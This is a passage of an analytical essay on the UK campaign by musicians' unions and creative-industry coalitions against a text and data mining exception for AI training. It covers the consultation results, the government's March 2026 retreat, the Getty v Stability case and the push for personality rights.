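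This approach was clever because it would make the AI company check what the label had done. If a large buyer insisted on proof of consent, the label would have a commercial reason to ask its musicians. But AI companies had little reason to insist on it when many denied needing a licence at all. The letter also demanded more than it said existing law required. It said that copying requires the explicit consent of "the creator or their licensee/appointed representatives", which seems to accept that someone other than the creator can sometimes give permission. The CRA later joined the coalition, whose principles omit the CRA's request for creator consent.

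Unions also worked together on a motion about workplace rights at the Labour conference in September 2024. The Labour Party's *Addendum to CAC Report 2* (2024) shows that Unite moved it, the MU seconded it and the shopworkers' union USDAW backed it. The motion called for union consultation on new technology, protection from automated decisions about hiring and discipline, a right to switch off, and a ban on using AI to blacklist union members. It said that "human creators" should have a voice in the digital transition, but it didn't mention copyright, licences or training data. Delegates passed it after hearing Pohl argue for consent, but it didn't commit the party to opposing a TDM exception.

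The union's motions to the TUC were closer to its own position. An earlier motion asked the TUC to lobby for "the original human creators, not just the current rights holders" to have an unwaivable right to decide whether AI could train on their music. Musicians would not be able to sign this right away in a contract.

The MU put forward *Motion 64 Copyright reform* (2025) to the TUC. It called for payment from AI-generated music and streaming, disclosure of the works used in training, and labelling of AI output. It also called for musicians to be able to raise old royalty rates, and for featured artists, songwriters and composers to be able to reclaim rights from labels and publishers after a certain period. According to the motion, the major labels had refused to give musicians a greater share of streaming revenue "despite intense government pressure". The motion didn't mention the TDM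 exception, but Equity's *Motion 62 Generative AI and creative workers’ rights* (2025) called for a campaign against it.

Congress combined these and other motions into the TUC's *C10 AI and the creative industries* and passed it. Equity moved it and the MU seconded it, with support from the National Union of Journalists, Artists' Union England and Prospect. This committed the TUC to fighting the government's exception and to helping musicians get their rights back from labels. UK Music could support the first aim but seems unlikely to support the second, because the BPI is one of its members.

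The Musicians' Union also tried to reach Labour through the party's local members. Its *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) offered a sample motion that musicians could take to their constituency parties. In the motion, the union could ask for what it wanted without first getting the labels to agree.

### Was the message too simple?

The campaigners insisted that the law was already clear. The Creative Rights in AI Coalition's *Make It Fair* (2025) said that the only uncertainty was about who had used British works without paying. That is a reasonable reading of the law on commercial copying in the UK, but it is less convincing for models trained abroad. In its December 2025 evidence, the coalition asked ministers to state that any model offered in the UK must comply with UK copyright law wherever it was trained, which suggests that the law was not already clear on that point.

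That evidence also exaggerated how well rightsholders were doing in the United States. It cited Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors, worth at least $3,000 per title, and said it was "increasingly clear" that unlicensed training was not fair use. But the judge in that case had ruled in June 2025 that the training itself was fair use. The settlement covered pirated books that the company had downloaded and kept.

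CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, made a more general complaint. The day after the newspaper covers appeared, its *Copyright and AI* (2025) remarked "Money is being spent!" beside a photograph of a news stand, and said it was important to "tone down the discussion" and consider the evidence. It found the various lobbies' arguments plausible but the law and policy extraordinarily complex.

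CREATe wanted permission to remain the default because it thought the government's proposed opt-out would be hard to implement, raise costs and make it harder for new companies to enter the market. But it disagreed with the coalition about research. CREATe said the limits of the existing research exception obstruct collaboration even between universities. It proposed allowing copying for all research until a product reaches the market, when licensing and transparency duties would begin. The coalition wanted the government to rule out any new text and data mining exception, so it would presumably have opposed this one.

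The coalition does not seem to have answered CREATe directly. In May 2025 it published ten "myth busters" about AI, and in December it was still telling Parliament that the law was "absolutely clear". A campaign that needs thousands of people to email their MPs has reason to keep its message simple, and a proposal that distinguishes between research before and after a product launch would be hard to explain on a newspaper cover.

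CREATe also raised a problem that the coalition's principles had left out. It found that licensing was spreading worldwide whatever the UK decided, but that the income "does not translate transparently into royalties for authors and performers". It recommended giving authors and performers a legal right to a share of the licensing money that publishers and producers negotiate with AI companies, a right that would be worth more to a session musician than anything Make It Fair asked for.

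## Did the campaign change government policy?

The campaign was probably the main reason ministers dropped option 3 in March 2026, just over a year after the newspaper covers and the silent album. By then the campaigners had lost a long fight in Parliament but dominated a public consultation. Ministers also had little economic evidence for the plan, and several of the AI companies they hoped to attract disliked it too.

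### The Data Bill

The Commons culture and science committees sent ministers a joint recommendation on AI and copyright in February 2025. Meanwhile, peers were trying to use the Data (Use and Access) Bill to change the law directly. This was a government bill on subjects such as digital identity that was already going through Parliament.

Baroness Kidron, an independent peer and film director, led the effort. Her amendments would have made AI developers disclose which copyright works they had used in training. This would have made the existing law much easier to enforce, though it would not have ruled out option 3.

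On 10 May 2025, more than 400 musicians, writers and artists, including Elton John, Dua Lipa and Paul McCartney, wrote to the prime minister, Keir Starmer, asking him to support the change. Two days later the Lords voted for it by 272 to 125.

The Lords amendment failed because the government opposed it and had a large majority in the Commons. Ministers said they should not legislate on one part of the problem before they had finished analysing the consultation. They also invoked financial privilege, a rule that lets the Commons reject a Lords amendment because it would cost public money. Peers sent back new versions, and *AI and Copyright*, by the law firm Wiggin, describes the exchange as drawn-out "ping-pong" between the two houses. The unelected Lords can delay a government bill but usually give way eventually, as they did in June.

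The Act instead required the government to publish, by 18 March 2026, an economic impact assessment of all four options and a report on the use of copyright works in AI development. According to the UK government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress* (2025), the report had to make proposals on technical standards, access to data, disclosure, licensing and enforcement. It also had to consider AI models developed abroad and the effects on individuals and small firms.

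None of this gave musicians new rights. But ministers now had to publish the economic case for a plan they had already said they preferred, and that case turned out to be weak.

### The consultation results

The government published two sets of results. The first covered only responses submitted through its online form, and the second also included preferences expressed by email.

| | Online responses only (December 2025) | Including emails (March 2026) |
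|---|---|---|
| Responses | 10,112 | 11,520 |
| Option 1: require licences in all cases | 88% | 81% |
| Option 0: leave the law as it is | 7% | 10% |
| Option 3: exception with opt-out | 3% | 3% |
| Option 2: broad exception | 0.5% | Lowest of the four; no percentage given |

So the 88% figure does not describe all 11,520 responses. If the March percentages are shares of that total, only around 430 of the 1,410 emails can have backed option 1, and a similar number backed option 0. The emails seem to have been less one-sided than the online responses, perhaps because many stated no preference. The difference between options 0 and 1 matters less than it looks because, according to the UK Government, many supporters of option 1 were happy with copyright law itself and mainly wanted transparency and better enforcement.

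These results don't measure public opinion. Nobody drew a random sample, and a musician who fears for her income has far more reason to fill in a long government form than someone who uses a chatbot at work. More than 3,000 responses also used templates supplied by organisations. People who sent a template may hold the view sincerely, but the total partly reflects how well each organisation reached its supporters. The YouGov poll from the coalition's launch is better evidence of what the public thought, although it didn't ask about an opt-out.

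A consultation can still be informative when its respondents aren't representative. About 80 officials read the responses without using AI and recorded respondents' arguments as well as their preferences. They found that most of the creative industries strongly opposed option 3, while most technology companies favoured option 3 or option 2.

### What ministers dropped and what they kept open

In March 2026 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee recommended against the exception. The government's report followed on 18 March. Ministers promised to "carefully consider" the committee's findings as they continued their work, which suggests the committee added to the pressure but did not settle the policy.

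The UK Government said that a broad exception with an opt-out was "no longer the government's preferred way forward", citing strong views in the consultation, gaps in the evidence, and rapid changes in AI and in other countries' laws. It also decided not to pursue option 2 "at this time" and not to extend UK copyright law to models developed abroad, so the law stayed the same.

Ministers said they would consider other approaches and did not promise to keep the existing position. The report discussed a narrower exception for scientific research or for public-interest work such as detecting harmful content online. Officials suggested that such an exception could exclude copying music to build a model that generates competing music. The MU had made a similar distinction, so it might be able to accept a well-drafted research exception, although the Creative Rights in AI Coalition opposed any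 new exception.

Another option was to let developers use any lawfully accessible work if they paid a fee set by law. India was considering a version of this. Copyright holders would lose the right to refuse, and officials doubted that all sides would consider any fee fair.

The government's planned work included:

- a taskforce on labelling AI-generated content;
- a review of how creators can control their work online, including best practice on disclosing training data;
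- a consultation on digital replicas, which are AI imitations of a real person's voice or appearance;
- further work on access to datasets, including through the Creative Content Exchange, a planned marketplace for digitised cultural and creative material;
- the removal of copyright protection from works that a computer generates without a human author.

The last of these could help musicians, because a company would gain less from a wholly AI-generated song if anyone could copy it. The Creative Content Exchange may do little for session players, since the organisations that control the collections would presumably be the sellers.

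The music industry was relieved but wary. Complete Music Update concluded that the government now had "basically no plan at all". Sophie Jones of the BPI welcomed the decision and said any new exception for AI training would be "deeply damaging". Tom Kiehl of UK Music urged ministers to "go further and rule out resurrecting this plan", as Australia had done in October 2025 when it ruled out a text and data mining exception. Ed Newton-Rex warned that "weakening copyright law is very much still on the table".

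Neither Pohl nor the MU appears in Complete Music Update's round-up. The withdrawal of option 3 did not help solve the problem of session musicians and the labels' AI deals, which Pohl raised with Jarvis six months later.

### The technology companies' case

Technology companies had serious arguments for changing the law. One was that no company can bargain with every copyright owner, so requiring licences favours firms rich enough to buy access to large catalogues. The Startup Coalition, which represents early-stage British technology companies, supported option 2 and said the alternatives would entrench the advantages of the "tech giants".

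The creative industries replied that a licensing market was already developing. The Independent Publishers' Guild told the government that 39% of its members had licensed content to AI companies or were actively discussing it. Getty Images, a prominent opponent of unlicensed training, announced a licensing deal with OpenAI in June 2026. *Why is the world's largest image library partnering with OpenAI?* (Gould, 2026) calls the deal a "display agreement", so it may be weak evidence about training licences. The market also seems to work better for large catalogues than small ones. The Association of Independent Music said that only "very few smaller AI developers" had approached independent labels.

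Technology companies also pointed out that they could train models elsewhere. The Startup Coalition predicted that models would learn from British data whatever the UK decided, and that Britain would miss the "economic upside". This is a good argument against relying on UK copyright law to control training, but it also weakens the case for an exception, because a firm that already trains its models in the United States has little reason to move. The UK Government accepted that option 3 might not be decisive for many firms, because they also consider energy costs, computing power and the law in other countries. It thought the firms most likely to use the option were small ones that could not easily manage the cost and legal risk of training abroad.

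There was also concern that strict rules would keep AI products out of Britain. Technology firms warned against applying UK copyright law to foreign models, and the government agreed that developers might delay releases, restrict features or withdraw. That would hurt British startups that build on those models. Detailed disclosure rules might have a similar effect, and the firms wanted industry to lead on transparency and make only high-level commitments. But the EU already requires some disclosure and AI companies still sell products there, so the risk depends on how much detail the UK requires.

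The case for an exception is strongest for uses that don't compete with the original works. The BioIndustry Association told the government that once a researcher has lawful access to information, the law should treat analysis by software the same as reading by a person. A drug company that analyses scientific papers is not trying to replace the people who wrote them, while a music generator may well take work from the musicians whose recordings trained it.

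### How much did the campaign matter?

The first reason ministers gave for changing their position was the strength of feeling in the consultation, which the campaign helped to produce. Complete Music Update described "public protests and relentless lobbying" followed by a year in which ministers backtracked. An article in the National Law Review treated the consultation results as a success for a "well-coordinated campaign" by rightsholders. Roberto Neri, chief executive of The Ivors Academy, credited "sustained engagement across the creative industries", though he has an interest in saying so.

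AI companies' objections made the plan easier to abandon. Several developers of large models told the government that if opting out was easy, too many copyright owners would do it for the exception to have much effect. Creators feared that if opting out was difficult, few would manage it and the plan would amount to option 2, an exception with no opt-out. Ministers needed an opt-out that was easy to use but that most owners would choose not to use, and nobody had a convincing design for one.

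The two sides also disagreed about timing. The MU wanted companies to stop using works they had already scraped. OpenAI said that if owners could opt out at any time, each new training run would involve "a cycle of verification, removal, and retraining". Some technology firms gave option 3 lukewarm support. Google backed a modified version, and techUK said that some of its members saw it as the "minimum bar necessary" for the UK to stay competitive. Most of the creative industries opposed the option.

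Weak economic evidence is probably the best rival explanation. The government admitted it had "limited and uncertain evidence" on how copyright affects AI in the UK, and did not know how much investment a change in the law would attract. Its impact assessment gave only "an illustration of the likely costs and benefits". But there is no sign that the evidence was better in December 2024, when ministers preferred option 3 anyway. The most likely reasons the gaps later mattered more are the political damage ministers risked by going ahead and the impact assessment that peers had forced them to publish.

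Unsettled law abroad gave ministers a reason to wait. American courts had not settled whether training was fair use, and European courts were still interpreting the EU exception on which option 3 was modelled. A British exception might attract more companies if the United States turned out to be stricter than expected, but hardly any if it turned out to be more permissive. This uncertainty explains a delay better than it explains why ministers gave up their preference.

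The campaigners got ministers to withdraw an unpopular proposal, which was the easiest concession to make. They did not get a legal duty to disclose training data or a promise to rule out other exceptions. The government would probably have offered more if the coalition's arguments had persuaded it. It seems more likely that it wanted a way out of a damaging row.

The MU's contribution is hard to separate from its allies' because both of its main alliances argued against option 3 in the consultation. The Creators' Rights Alliance told the government that opting out would be "significantly burdensome" for individual creators and "impossible" for those with large volumes of work. UK Music objected that "consent must be obtained, never assumed", which is almost exactly what the MU tells record labels.

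### Why keeping the law may not get musicians paid

The High Court case between Getty Images and Stability AI shows how hard it is to use UK law against a model trained abroad. Getty accused Stability of training its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on millions of Getty's photographs without permission. The case could have directly tested whether AI training infringes UK copyright, but Getty had no evidence that the training happened in Britain and dropped that claim at the end of the trial in June 2025, according to Travers Smith's *A limited win for the AI industry*. Getty also abandoned its copyright claim over the images the model produced, as Hogan Lovells noted in *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*.

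Its remaining copyright claim was for secondary infringement, which means importing or dealing in an infringing copy while knowing, or having reason to believe, that it is one. The judge rejected this claim too on 4 November 2025, because there was no evidence that the model contained any of the relevant works.

Getty argues that something can legally be an "infringing copy" without containing an actual copy. In December 2025, a High Court judge gave Getty permission to appeal on that point, saying it had "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and software (Tobitt, 2025). Getty took the argument to the Court of Appeal in late 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

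Suppose an AI company copies the session violinist's recording in California, trains a music generator on it and sells the generator in Britain. Under the High Court's ruling, UK law gives her label no claim over the imported model unless the label can show that the model contains or reproduces the recording. Models sometimes memorise works, but this is difficult to prove. The label could sue in the United States, where the company would defend the copying as fair use.

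If the court accepts Getty's interpretation, the label might have a claim in Britain because the training would have infringed copyright if it had taken place there. The label would still have to show that the company knew or had reason to believe this. Any money might go to the label alone, depending on the violinist's contract. The appeal is unlikely to settle whether training in Britain is unlawful, because Getty gave up that part of its case.

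UK law applies when a British company adapts a foreign model by training it further in Britain on new recordings. Keeping the law unchanged therefore preserved a right of some value, but the largest developers can mostly avoid it by training their models abroad.

### After March 2026

The promised work went slowly. On 13 October 2026 Dame Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons culture committee, wrote to the creative industries minister, Ian Murray, to ask who in government was now responsible for AI and copyright. In her letter, *AI and copyright* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked when ministers would launch the consultation on digital replicas, which had been due that summer. She also asked whether the labelling taskforce would still publish an interim report in the autumn, when the review of creators' controls would appear, and what ministers were doing to help smaller creators license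 their work collectively.

Ministers were still offering best practice on training transparency rather than a legal duty. In *Protect creators' rights*, a petition to Parliament, Phelan asked for a law requiring developers to disclose the works they used in enough detail for creators to identify their own. The petition collected more than 10,000 signatures, and the government replied on 27 August 2026 that it would look at best practice as part of the review it had announced in March.

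Performers were also campaigning about digital replicas, which copyright covers poorly because it protects recordings of a voice but not the voice itself. In early December 2026, 5,000 performers signed an open letter calling for legal protection for their voices and likenesses, according to Noizii's *UK Petition Launched for Personality Rights Protection* (2026). The actors' union Equity demanded new personality rights in its own petition (Megaphone UK, *Protect Performers*). The MU published *Beyond Copyright*, in which the intellectual property expert Hayleigh Bosher examined why existing law may not be enough and how personality rights could give musicians more control.

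Parliament could draft a personality right so that it belongs to the performer even where a label owns the recording, which is close to what the Council of Music Makers asked for in 2023. The right would help singers with recognisable voices most, and session violinists much less.
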